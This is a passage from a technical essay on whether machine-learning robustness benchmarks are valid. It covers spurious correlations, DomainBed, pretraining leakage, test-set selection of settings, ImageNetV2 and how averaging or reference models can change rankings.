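- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training (ERM) should produce models that do much worse on some groups than on others, since the methods exist to fix that problem.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

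The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, for how much harder a spurious correlation makes the task. They train the same network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with extra weight on images from rare groups. The weight is the size of the training set divided by the size of the group, which for waterbirds on land is 4,795 / 56, or about 86. They then compare how well the two networks predict the labels of the worst group in the test set:

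K = log [P(labels of worst group | images, reweighted model) / P(labels of worst group | images, ERM model)]

If the reweighted model gives the correct label of an image a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.3, that image contributes log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. A high K means that discouraging the use of the spurious correlation greatly helps the worst group. K also reflects whether the network can exploit the link between background and label, which a count of how often they occur together does not. K fell when Bell and colleagues made the backgrounds in Waterbirds noisy, and so less useful as a clue, and rose when they made the birds noisy.

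For each benchmark, they then measured how quickly its agreement with others declined as the difference in K grew. The table shows this rate as "convergence", where higher is better. The two columns before it give standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (ERM) | Spread across methods | Convergence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | Passes |
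| Citybirds (birds on urban or rural backgrounds) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | Passes |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | Passes |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | Passes |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | Passes |
| Coloured MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | Passes |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | Passes |
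| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | Fails all three |
| Animals vs. Plants (from Asia or Europe) | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Fails convergence |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Fails convergence |

Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants so that the region would be of no practical use as a clue, so its failing their test is a sign that the test works. They don't blame the designers of MultiNLI, who made it for another purpose. NICO++ counts as valid in their analysis although its K is −0.47, meaning the reweighted network did worse than the ordinary one on its worst group. On this account, Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree because they test different things. That explanation is reasonable, but it also makes NICO++ a doubtful test of how well a method deals with spurious correlations.

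For someone with a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating its K and choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the nearest K. In their tests on eight datasets, this rule did better than choosing by an average over benchmarks on four and tied on one. But the gains were small, and on MetaShift the chosen method scored 7.7 points lower than the method with the best average over valid benchmarks. By their figures, mean worst-group accuracy over all eight datasets was 71.8% with the nearest-benchmark rule and 72.3% with the method that had the best average. Their case for dropping invalid benchmarks is somewhat better supported, since doing so before averaging led to a better choice on six of nine datasets.

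### When agreement is weak evidence

The requirement of discriminative power assumes that the methods really differ. If 22 methods were equally good, a perfect benchmark would give them equal scores and fail the requirement. Robustness methods could plausibly be equally good, given that their scores on DomainBed differed little from those of ordinary training.

Benchmarks can agree with one another and still all be invalid. Convergent evidence traditionally came from comparing a new test with an already validated one. Desai and colleagues note that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated in this way, so a new benchmark can only be compared with others that may also be wrong. Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks that have passed their first two requirements, but a benchmark can separate groups and methods clearly for the wrong reason. If five X-ray benchmarks all reward models for recognising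 a scanner's mark, they will agree, and a sixth with the mark removed from its images would look like the invalid one.

Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the software that generates Waterbirds, changing only the backgrounds and keeping the same group sizes. Agreement between the two is a useful check on the procedure, but it is closer to repeating one test than to confirming it with another. All the image benchmarks in the study also use the same network design and ImageNet pretraining, and most have group labels. A method that depends on those labels could do well on every benchmark and still not help a hospital that doesn't know which groups its model is failing.

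Desai and colleagues' comparison of 56 benchmarks shows how strong such shared influences can be, although it covers the abilities and safety of language models, not robustness to distribution shift. They ran 53 models on every benchmark and correlated the rankings, after dropping eight benchmarks whose results were saturated or depended too much on output format. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, agreed well with one another, but often just as well with benchmarks of another ability, such as knowledge. As with accuracy on the line, high agreement was poor evidence that the tests measured separate properties. Desai and colleagues suggest that general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks, but their analysis does not remove its effect.

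In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). One multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests gave results more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of refusal tests with open-ended answers. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, this is like two questionnaires agreeing because they share a format.

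Because there is no validated standard, Desai and colleagues compare each benchmark with a group of others. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In BBQ, a model might read only that Maria and John go to the gym together and then have to answer who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Using a group protects against faults in any one benchmark but not against a fault that most of them share. Agreement is therefore more convincing when the benchmarks are built in different ways and when researchers also intervene directly, as Bell and colleagues did by adding noise to backgrounds and birds.

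### What a stable ranking supports

The best defense of benchmarks is that people rely on their rankings more than their scores, and rankings often stay the same when the data changes. Hardt (2025) argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, because accuracies don't carry over even between similar datasets. The most striking evidence comes from ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

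Freiesleben and Zezulka say the ImageNot comparison covered six learning algorithms. If all orders were equally likely, six algorithms would match a given order once in 720 times. They also cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues, in which 16 ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on other image tasks. They conclude that ImageNet can support claims about progress in image classification if those claims are about rankings rather than error rates.

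This evidence is strongest for models whose scores are far apart. AlexNet and the designs that replaced it differed by many points, so only a drastic change of data would reverse their order. The order of close competitors is less secure. Even in ImageNetV2, where the overall order hardly changed, Recht and colleagues list several neighbours near the top that swapped places in one version of the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka also report that gains between models shrank when experts allowed several correct labels for each image.

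In ImageNot, researchers trained the networks afresh on the new data, so the result shows that a good design remains good when retrained, which is different from robustness to distribution shift. A laboratory with thousands of its own labelled slides can reasonably use an ImageNet ranking to decide which design to train on them, but a hospital that buys a tumour detector and runs it unchanged needs evidence about how trained models rank after a shift. Accuracy on the line provides that evidence for some shifts, but on the tumour slides, models with equal ID accuracy had OOD accuracy ranging from chance to 95%.

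A stable ranking can therefore support tracking progress in network design, choosing a design to retrain and, where the linear trend holds, shortlisting finished models for local testing. It can't justify approving a model, because even the best of ten detectors may still miss too many tumours. Nor can it show that one model is more robust than another in any sense beyond accuracy, since the ranking may simply reflect general accuracy.

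Hardt's evidence is compatible with the disagreement that Bell and colleagues found, because they ranked different things. ImageNot compares network designs that differ greatly in overall quality. The mitigation methods were changes to how developers train a model, and on images all of them used the same kind of network, ResNet-50. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general quality, which varies with standard deviation G, and an independent effect specific to the benchmark, with standard deviation S. The correlation between two benchmarks is then

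r = G² / (G² + S²)

If network designs differ by G = 10 points in general quality and S = 3 points in benchmark-specific performance, the correlation between their scores on two benchmarks is 0.92. The correlation falls to 0.03 for methods on a shared network that differ by G = 1 and S = 6, even though their scores on each benchmark are about six points apart.

The negative correlation between the Waterbirds and NICO++ rankings suggests that some methods have opposite effects on the two benchmarks, since independent effects alone would leave the rankings unrelated. Reweighting, for example, gives more weight to rare groups, which assumes that a spurious correlation is holding the model back. That assumption is right for Waterbirds, where reweighting helped the worst group, but on NICO++ reweighting hurt the worst group. A better network can help under many kinds of shift, whereas whether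 a mitigation method helps depends on the kind of shift. A developer therefore has more reason to trust a general ranking when choosing a network than when choosing a mitigation method.

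## Missing shifts and irrelevant influences on the score

Methods for improving robustness may differ so little from ordinary training because many benchmarks leave out the shifts these methods are supposed to handle. Messick would call such an omission construct underrepresentation. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as what a network learned before the experiment began, which he would call construct-irrelevant variance.

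### Ordinary training on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested every method with the same network designs, the same random alterations of the training images and 20 random choices of settings. They ran the whole study three times to see how much chance affected the results. Over DomainBed's seven datasets, the best specialised method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, against 67.0% for ERM. CORAL makes a network's internal features statistically similar across domains. The worst specialised method, group DRO, averaged 65.5%. ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets they compared. On Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, ERM scored 67.5%, against a published best of 65.5%.

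The comparison with published results is somewhat unfair to the older methods, most of which used smaller networks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some might overtake ERM with modern techniques. Their own experiment under equal conditions is better evidence, and in it none of the eight specialised methods had a substantial advantage on these datasets. This may be because the methods do not work, or because the datasets contain little for them to correct.

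Many of the methods look for features whose relation to the label stays the same in every domain. That helps only if some other feature's relation to the label changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every one of the seven datasets except Coloured MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, a new domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise classes DomainBed, apart from Coloured MNIST, as a test of unfamiliar domains and not of spurious correlations. *OoD Bench* (2022) lists PACS among the datasets dominated by diversity shift, where the test images are of an unfamiliar kind, and notes that researchers had long concentrated on such datasets.

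The satellite images in WILDS have a similar gap. According to *Spawrious*, the labels occur in different proportions in Africa and elsewhere, so a model could learn to use the region as a clue. But the main difference between the training and test images is that the test images are several years newer. The link between region and label does not reverse, so relying on it may never lower a model's score.

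### When a shift exposes a spurious correlation

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem affects most leading benchmarks. In Stanford HAI's explanation of the term, a benchmark is misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the shifted data. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. One such condition, as stated in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that a non-causal correlation with the label reverses on the shifted data or its signal becomes sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

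Coloured MNIST shows how much the link between colour and label must weaken before a model that relies on colour scores worse than one that relies on shape. The task is to sort digits, each coloured red or green, into two classes. The designers deliberately made some labels wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. In the usual training data, colour predicts the label 85% of the time, so on similar data a model that uses only colour gets 85% and a model that uses only shape gets 75%. On new data, the colour model's accuracy equals the percentage of digits whose colour agrees with their label, so it scores below the shape model only when that percentage is under 75%.

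| Colour agrees with label | Colour-only model | Shape-only model | Gain from relying on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | +15 points |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | +5 points |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | −15 points |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | −65 points |

A shift that reduces agreement from 85% to 80% lowers the colour model's score by five points. The colour model still scores highest, so a benchmark with this shift would mislead people who used its ranking to judge which model avoids spurious correlations. At 60%, colour still agrees with the label more often than not, but it is a worse guide than shape. The correlation therefore becomes harmful once it is less reliable than the features the model would otherwise have used, even if it doesn't reverse.

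Giving a model both clues does not solve the problem. If colour and shape vary independently among digits with the same label, the two clues conflict on 32.5% of the training digits, and colour is right in about 65% of those conflicts. A model that maximises its training accuracy will therefore follow colour whenever the clues conflict, and so give the same answers as a model given only colour.

The same numbers show why a harmful shift can disturb accuracy on the line, the usual rise of OOD accuracy with ID accuracy. Take a group of models that differ only in w, the share of digits on which they follow colour instead of shape. If colour agrees with the label on q% of the test digits, then

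ID accuracy = 75 + 10 × w

OOD accuracy = 75 + (q − 75) × w

Each extra point of ID accuracy therefore changes OOD accuracy by (q − 75) / 10 points. OOD accuracy rises by 0.5 points when q = 80 and falls by 6.5 points when q = 10.

Salaudeen and colleagues prove more generally that the line disappears when their conditions hold, so they treat its presence as a warning sign. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed the line, which suggests that those datasets are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. Stanford HAI reports that the audit covered image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and that an analysis of online comments found that spurious correlations are also a concern in text.

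The warning sign depends on which models the auditor includes. Suppose every model follows colour on half the digits, and the models differ only in how well they read shapes, with shape accuracies from 60% to 75%. Their ID accuracies run from 72.5% to 80%. With colours reversed in the test (q = 10), their OOD accuracies run from 35% to 42.5%. They all lie exactly on a rising line, although each has lost 37.5 points by relying on colour. An audit therefore needs models that differ in how much they rely on the suspect feature. The absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark is well specified either, because wrong training labels can also break the line, as Sanyal and colleagues showed. Changing the feature directly, such as by recolouring the digits, is a more conclusive test.

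Whether a benchmark contains a harmful shift also depends on its training domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts from the three usual domains of Coloured MNIST, where colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Adding a domain whose colours mostly agree with the label left accuracy in the worst domain far below the median. The gap was much smaller when the added domain had mostly reversed colours, because models could then learn from a second reversed domain when the first was held out. A designer could therefore remove most of the difficulty without changing the test images.

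This also explains ERM's average of 52.0% on Coloured MNIST in DomainBed, where only one of the three tests penalises reliance on colour. When the test domain is one of the two in which colour usually agrees with the label, the training data consist of the other one and the reversed domain. If the domains are equally large, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the training data, so ERM should learn shapes and score up to 75%. When the reversed domain is held out, ERM should learn colours and score 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3%, close to the actual result.

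Specialised methods do not always beat ERM even when the harmful shift is present. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments that added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Some methods beat ERM, but the difference was significant only when the correlation was so extreme that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it flipped. Even then, the methods did much worse than ERM did on data without the added correlation. Missing shifts therefore probably help explain why ERM did so well on DomainBed, but better benchmarks would not necessarily show that the specialised methods work well.

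Scores also depend on the kind of spurious feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that methods using group information are better suited to datasets such as Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, where the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, than to DomainBed, where the shifts are subtler. It also reports that ERM's disadvantage can shrink with more data. In one version of Coloured MNIST, ERM's deficit against a model given the digits in grey fell from 13 points with 500 training images to 3 with 2,000.

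### Whether harmful shifts are rare

Defenders of the existing benchmarks can argue that harmful shifts are left out because they are uncommon. They can point out that most of the shifted datasets come from real hospitals, cameras and websites, whereas Coloured MNIST is artificial. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* reports that researchers commonly take accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, but argues that pooling different kinds of example can hide these correlations.

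If the defender is right, relying on a spurious correlation may be sensible for someone who cares only about average accuracy. Suppose a model will run at many sites. In most of them, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, and in a few reversed sites it agrees 10% of the time. The colour model has the higher average accuracy as long as fewer than one site in 14 is reversed. A company that sorts holiday photographs might accept that trade-off, but a hospital has less reason to, because patients at a reversed site gain nothing from good results elsewhere.

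The datasets are also weak evidence of which shifts are common, because researchers chose them partly for their availability and nobody has drawn a random sample of the shifts that occur in deployment. Harmful shifts also occur naturally. For example, a model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain used to treat them faces such a shift whenever it is used on patients who have not yet been treated. To find more such cases, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can quickly change which patients come to a hospital and how doctors treat them, and so break correlations that had been stable for years.

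How much this gap matters depends on what users conclude from the score. DomainBed could support a claim that a training method usually keeps its accuracy when image style changes, but it omits most of the evidence relevant to a claim that the method avoids spurious correlations. Harm resulting from this omission would count against the validity of the second claim under the attribution condition.

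### Robot tests that resembled training

The robot benchmark LIBERO had an even wider gap. It consists of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and many control policies now succeed at more than 90% of them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* points out that the original test involved hardly any shift from the training conditions. Some high-scoring policies still made the same grasping movement when the target object was missing. They also moved in nearly the same way when meaningless text replaced the instruction, or reached for the place where the object usually stood in training.

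*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), an earlier benchmark with a similar name, found that policies with success rates above 90% fell to 0.0% when the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings were changed. It attributes this to rote memorisation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* is rightly more cautious, because the failures show that the policies ignore relevant changes, but not why. For example, if the scene alone usually revealed which task to do, a policy could learn to ignore instructions without memorising particular movements.

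Other successors report much smaller drops, partly because they change different things. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) contains 10,030 variants of the tasks, covering seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the ABot-M0 policy on these variants without training it on them, and the policy's success rate fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03%. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, including the camera mounting, calibration, control rate and table height. The pooled success rate of the policies they tested fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at medium severity and to 50.9% at the highest.

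The original test could also mislead someone choosing between policies. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy FastWAM beat π0.5 by 97.8% to 93.3% under normal conditions, but lost by 70.1% to 73.8% when changes occurred while the robot was working. One change to how the robot carries out its actions left 15 of the 17 policies with success rates of 5% or less, while the other two succeeded 71.7% and 86.7% of the time. A buyer could not have foreseen this difference from the standard scores, which were 95.0% and 98.5% for these two and as high as 97.8% for the others.

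Each successor covers only some of the changes a robot might face, and preparation for one set may not help with another. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes two versions of the OpenVLA-OFT policy, one of which had additional training on LIBERO-Plus data. Their average success rates under changes made before the task began were almost identical, at 59.2% with the LIBERO-Plus data and 59.3% without. Cui and colleagues similarly found that training on visual changes did not help with faults that leave the camera images unchanged. A high score on LIBERO-Plus therefore does not establish that a policy is robust in general.

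A successor can also provide training data that makes its shifts familiar. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keeps eight tasks for testing but provides 39,390 demonstrations of other tasks under its shifts to help developers train more robust policies. A policy trained on these demonstrations will already have seen the kinds of shift in the test, so its score will support only a claim about those kinds. The newest successor, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), compares runs under its perturbations with matched runs under clean conditions. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a shift from task difficulty, which is an irrelevant influence on many robustness scores.

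### Pretraining that covers the test domain

Most networks in these experiments train on a large general collection of images before they train on the benchmark's data. If that collection includes images like those in the test domain, a high score may show very little about generalisation from the training domains. A reading test has a similar problem when a pupil has already read the passage, although the network may have trained only on similar images and not on the test images themselves.

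Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* by comparing two ways of training a network that could already classify ImageNet. They trained either the whole network on the benchmark's training domains or only its last layer, which forces the network to rely on what it learned from ImageNet. The table gives their results on PACS. The distance column shows how much each test domain differs from ImageNet, measured by a standard statistic for comparing collections of images.

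| Held-out style | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Training the whole network on paintings, cartoons and sketches did not improve its accuracy on photographs, which resemble ImageNet. The 97% accuracy on photographs is therefore poor evidence that the network can generalise across styles. On sketches, training the whole network raised accuracy by 31 points, so that score reflects much more of what the network learned from the benchmark.

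On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave a higher average than training the whole network (67.9% against 65.5%). The order reversed for networks pretrained without labels (43.4% against 57.3% for one such network). Yu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's labels leak information about the test domains. Training only the last layer could also have an advantage because further training of the other layers can damage features that were already useful. But damage alone would not explain why the advantage tends to be greater for test domains closer to ImageNet.

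More direct evidence comes from changing the earlier training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes how researchers sorted web images into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings. They trained versions of CLIP, the model that learns from captioned images, on photographs alone and compared them with versions trained on equally large mixed samples. The photograph-only versions generalised much less well to other styles at every size the researchers tried. This is strong evidence that CLIP's apparent robustness to changes of style came partly from having seen the other styles.

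Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for the same influence in DomainBed's scores. CLIP converts both images and text into lists of numbers, and it classifies an image by finding the label whose numbers are most similar. For each test image, they measured how closely the image matched its correct label before any training on DomainBed:

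alignment = (image vector · label vector) / (length of image vector × length of label vector)

They discarded images with an alignment below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, because they often contained written words that revealed the answer. They split the remaining images at 0.21 into an aligned set and a misaligned set. The table gives average accuracy over five datasets. CLIPood is a specialised method that keeps a network close to its original state during further training.

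| | Aligned images | Misaligned images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 24.1 |
| CLIP with no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 30.9 |
| Network also trained on the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 |

On the undivided datasets, CLIPood beat ERM by 78.1% to 65.5%, a far larger margin than any method achieved in the original DomainBed study. CLIP scored 71.5% without further training, so ERM had made the network worse, and about half of CLIPood's lead came from avoiding that damage. The old finding that ordinary training (ERM) does as well as other methods does not hold for these networks, but much of the new methods' success comes from preserving abilities the network already had.

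The drop between the two sets overstates the effect of pretraining, because the misaligned images are also harder. Even networks that had trained on the test domain lost 15.2 points. It is fairer to compare CLIPood with those networks. It scores 6.3 points below them on aligned images and 18.7 below them on misaligned ones. Much of that shortfall comes from one dataset of animals photographed by automatic cameras. On the other four datasets, the average shortfall is 0.4 points for aligned images and 7.6 for misaligned ones, so the effect is smaller but remains.

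Alignment is also an indirect measure of what the training data contained. Since CLIP classifies images by this same similarity, alignment partly measures whether CLIP could already recognise the image. Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about how the alignment arose. They found that the object in misaligned images is often small and appears alongside other objects, and that the presence of a similar image in the earlier training data only weakly predicted accuracy. The split therefore shows that methods do best on images the network could already recognise, whatever the reason.

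### Choosing settings with test data

In ordinary machine learning, developers usually train several versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the one that scores best on held-back data from the training distribution. This can lead to the wrong choice when the test set is shifted. On Coloured MNIST, a model that uses colour would score 85% on held-back training data and one that uses shape would score 75%, so a developer would discard the shape model, even though it is the one that stays accurate after the shift.

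Selecting a model with data from the test domain avoids that mistake but gives the developer information that a real user may not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried both rules on ERM and on specialised methods such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. On Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with selection on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% with selection on the test domain. The change also reversed their order on the average over all seven datasets, where IRM went from 66.0% to 69.2% and ERM from 67.0% to 68.9%, almost entirely because of Coloured MNIST.

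If two papers use different selection rules, the difference between their scores may reflect the choice of rule more than the quality of the methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the selection rule as part of the method and ask researchers to label any result that used the test domain for selection. They also limit such selection to 20 evaluations on the test data per method. Yu and colleagues point out that test information can still leak when researchers follow the official rule, because they may have used earlier test results to decide which settings to try.

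Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several domains at once, because settings are less likely to suit all of them by chance. In four experiments, choosing settings separately for each test domain raised the average score by between 0.07 and 1.26 points over selection on training data. Requiring one choice of settings for three domains reduced that gain by 35% to 79%. No method in the original DomainBed study beat ERM's average by more than one point, so a one-point gain from leakage could be enough to make an ordinary method look like an advance.

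Whether selection on test data is an irrelevant influence on the score depends on how the score is used. A hospital that has a few hundred labelled slides of its own when it sets up a tumour detector can legitimately use them to choose settings, so a benchmark that allows such selection may predict how well the detector works there better than one that forbids it. The same benchmark would overestimate the detector's performance at a hospital with no labelled slides.

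### The drop on ImageNetV2

Irrelevant influences can also make models look less robust than they are, as in the drop of 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues tried to make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones. They asked several people whether each image showed its supposed class, and matched the two test sets by the share who said yes.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a statistical flaw in this matching. The share of yes answers from a handful of people is a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. If the new pool contains more ambiguous images than the old one, more of its high shares will be due to luck. Images from the two pools with equal shares will then differ in how recognisable they really are.

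A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of people would accept a clear image and 60% an ambiguous one, and that 80% of images in the old collection are clear, compared with 40% in the new pool. By Bayes' rule, among images that eight out of ten checkers accepted, about 86% of those from the old collection are clear, but only 52% of those from the new pool. The true acceptance rates of these images average 86% for the old collection and 75% for the new pool, although the measured rate is 80% for both.

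After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore seems to reflect harder images rather than a failure to generalize to a fresh sample of the same kind. The accuracies Recht and colleagues measured are still correct for the images they used, and the bias has little effect on the ranking of models, since all were tested on the same images. It mainly undermines the claim that classifiers lose 11 to 14 points on new photographs that are just like the old ones.

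### Confound or route to robustness

Broad pretraining is harder to classify as an irrelevant influence than a biased test set, because it helps models in new conditions. Someone who wants a sketch classifier has no reason to object that it was trained on millions of sketches. Whether that training makes the score misleading depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

Suppose a researcher claims that a new training method enables networks to generalise from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches. If the network had already been trained on sketches, the claim may be false even though the score is high. Because this earlier training is a confound, the researcher should compare methods on the same starting network and include that network without further training as a baseline. Yu and colleagues go further and recommend either starting from networks trained without labels or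 training from scratch.

Their stricter rule removes one threat to validity but may introduce the other by leaving out an important part of practice, which is how well a method preserves and adapts existing knowledge. Few developers would give up a strong pretrained network, and on Office-Home, switching to a starting point trained without labels lowered the accuracy of ordinary training from 65.5% to 57.3%. A method that ranks first under these conditions might not be best for the networks people actually use. It seems better to report both kinds of result than to treat either as the true measure.

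A buyer's claim is usually about a finished model, such as "this classifier will recognise our products in customers' sketches". If the customers' sketches resemble those in the test, it doesn't matter to the buyer whether the ability came from pretraining or from a clever method, so broad pretraining is a legitimate way to make the model work.

The problem returns if the buyer takes success on sketches as evidence that the model copes with unfamiliar images of any kind. For a network that has seen sketches, the test involved little or no shift, so it provides hardly any evidence about unfamiliar conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) therefore calls for harder tests of such networks. It reports that training CLIP further on ImageNet lowered accuracy on datasets that were more unlike ImageNet. A developer who adapts a model to a particular job can thus lose some of the benefit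 of broad pretraining.

Teterwak and colleagues expect pretrained networks to keep improving but argue that they will always fail on some specialised data. On their animal photographs, a current example, CLIPood averaged 58.5%, compared with 92.4% for a network that had also trained on images from the test locations. A larger pretraining collection might close the gap if it included enough images from similar cameras. Until then, a park that wants to count its animals would probably gain more from labelling some of its own photographs than from choosing the model with the best DomainBed average.

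## Averages and other aggregate scores

A park that chose a model by its DomainBed average would be relying partly on results for cartoons and handwritten digits. That would be sound only if the average had what Messick calls "structural fidelity", meaning that its parts combine the way the parts of the construct do. An average is compensatory, so a high result on one part makes up for a low result on another.

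### When one shift can make up for another

Averaging is right when users know the mix of conditions they will face and care only about the total number of mistakes. If w is the share of cases in each condition, then

overall accuracy = w₁ × accuracy₁ + … + w_C × accuracy_C

Suppose a warehouse sorts parcels by camera, and 80% of its images are clear, 15% are blurred and 5% are dark. A classifier that is right on 95% of the clear images, 80% of the blurred ones and 40% of the dark ones has an overall accuracy of 90%. Its poor result in the dark matters little because dark images are rare and a wrongly sorted parcel costs the same in any light. An unweighted average of the three accuracies is about 72%, which understates the classifier's accuracy in this warehouse because it treats the three conditions as equally common.

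Most benchmarks use the unweighted average, so the weight of each kind of shift depends on how many examples of it the benchmark includes. If ImageNet-C divided blur into twice as many types, blur would count for more in every model's score, even though it would be no more common in real photographs.

An average is unsuitable when a single failure is unacceptable, because high scores in some conditions can offset a low score in another. Suppose one pedestrian detector finds 99% of pedestrians in nine kinds of light and 50% in low sun, while another finds 94% in all ten. The first has the higher average, 94.1% to 94%, but it misses half the pedestrians in low sun, and its better performance in other light does nothing for them. For the same reason, no average can establish robustness in Freiesleben and Grote's strict sense.

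### How a reference model can decide the ranking

Some benchmarks rescale results before averaging them. ImageNet-C, for example, divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet. The choice of reference model can determine which model has the better average score. The table shows the error rates of two imaginary models on two corruptions, and the same errors divided by those of two possible reference models.

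| | Noise | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, error | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Model B, error | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| A, divided by reference errors of 80% and 60% | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| B, divided by reference errors of 80% and 60% | 0.500 | 0.700 | **0.600** |
| A, divided by reference errors of 40% and 80% | 0.500 | 0.750 | **0.625** |
| B, divided by reference errors of 40% and 80% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.7625 |

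B wins with the first reference model and A with the second, although neither A nor B has changed. Dividing by the reference model's error gives more weight to corruptions on which that model has lower error. A's error is 20 points lower than B's in noise and 18 points higher in fog, so A wins whenever noise has more than 0.9 times the weight of fog. Noise has 0.75 times the weight of fog with the first reference model (60/80) and twice the weight with the second (80/40). These weights depend on the reference model's errors and are unrelated to how often a user will meet noise or fog.

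A geometric mean avoids this dependence. A's is √(20 × 60) = 34.6% and B's is √(40 × 42) = 41.0%, and dividing by any reference model's error rates changes both by the same factor, so A's is always lower. But a geometric mean gives equal weight to equal proportional changes, so cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% improves the score as much as cutting one from 60% to 30%, which would prevent 30 times as many mistakes.

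Changing the formula can also reverse rankings in real results. Dünkel and colleagues report two versions of corruption error for their benchmark, CNS-Bench, both relative to AlexNet and both better when lower. On the ordinary version, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B scores 0.359 and the transformer DeiT3-B scores 0.396. On the version that first subtracts each model's error on unshifted images, ConvNeXt-B scores 0.686 and DeiT3-B scores 0.610. ConvNeXt-B makes fewer mistakes overall, but DeiT3-B loses slightly less accuracy as the shifts get stronger (12 points against 13 at the highest severity). The first version suits a buyer who wants the fewest mistakes, while the second is closer to what most definitions of robustness describe.

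### Benchmarks as elections

Another way to combine tests with different scales is to use only each test's ranking of the models, ignoring the size of the differences. Each ranking is then like a ballot in an election, with the models as candidates. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) describe the usual average as an "unspoken utilitarian" principle and propose ranking models by rules from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences.

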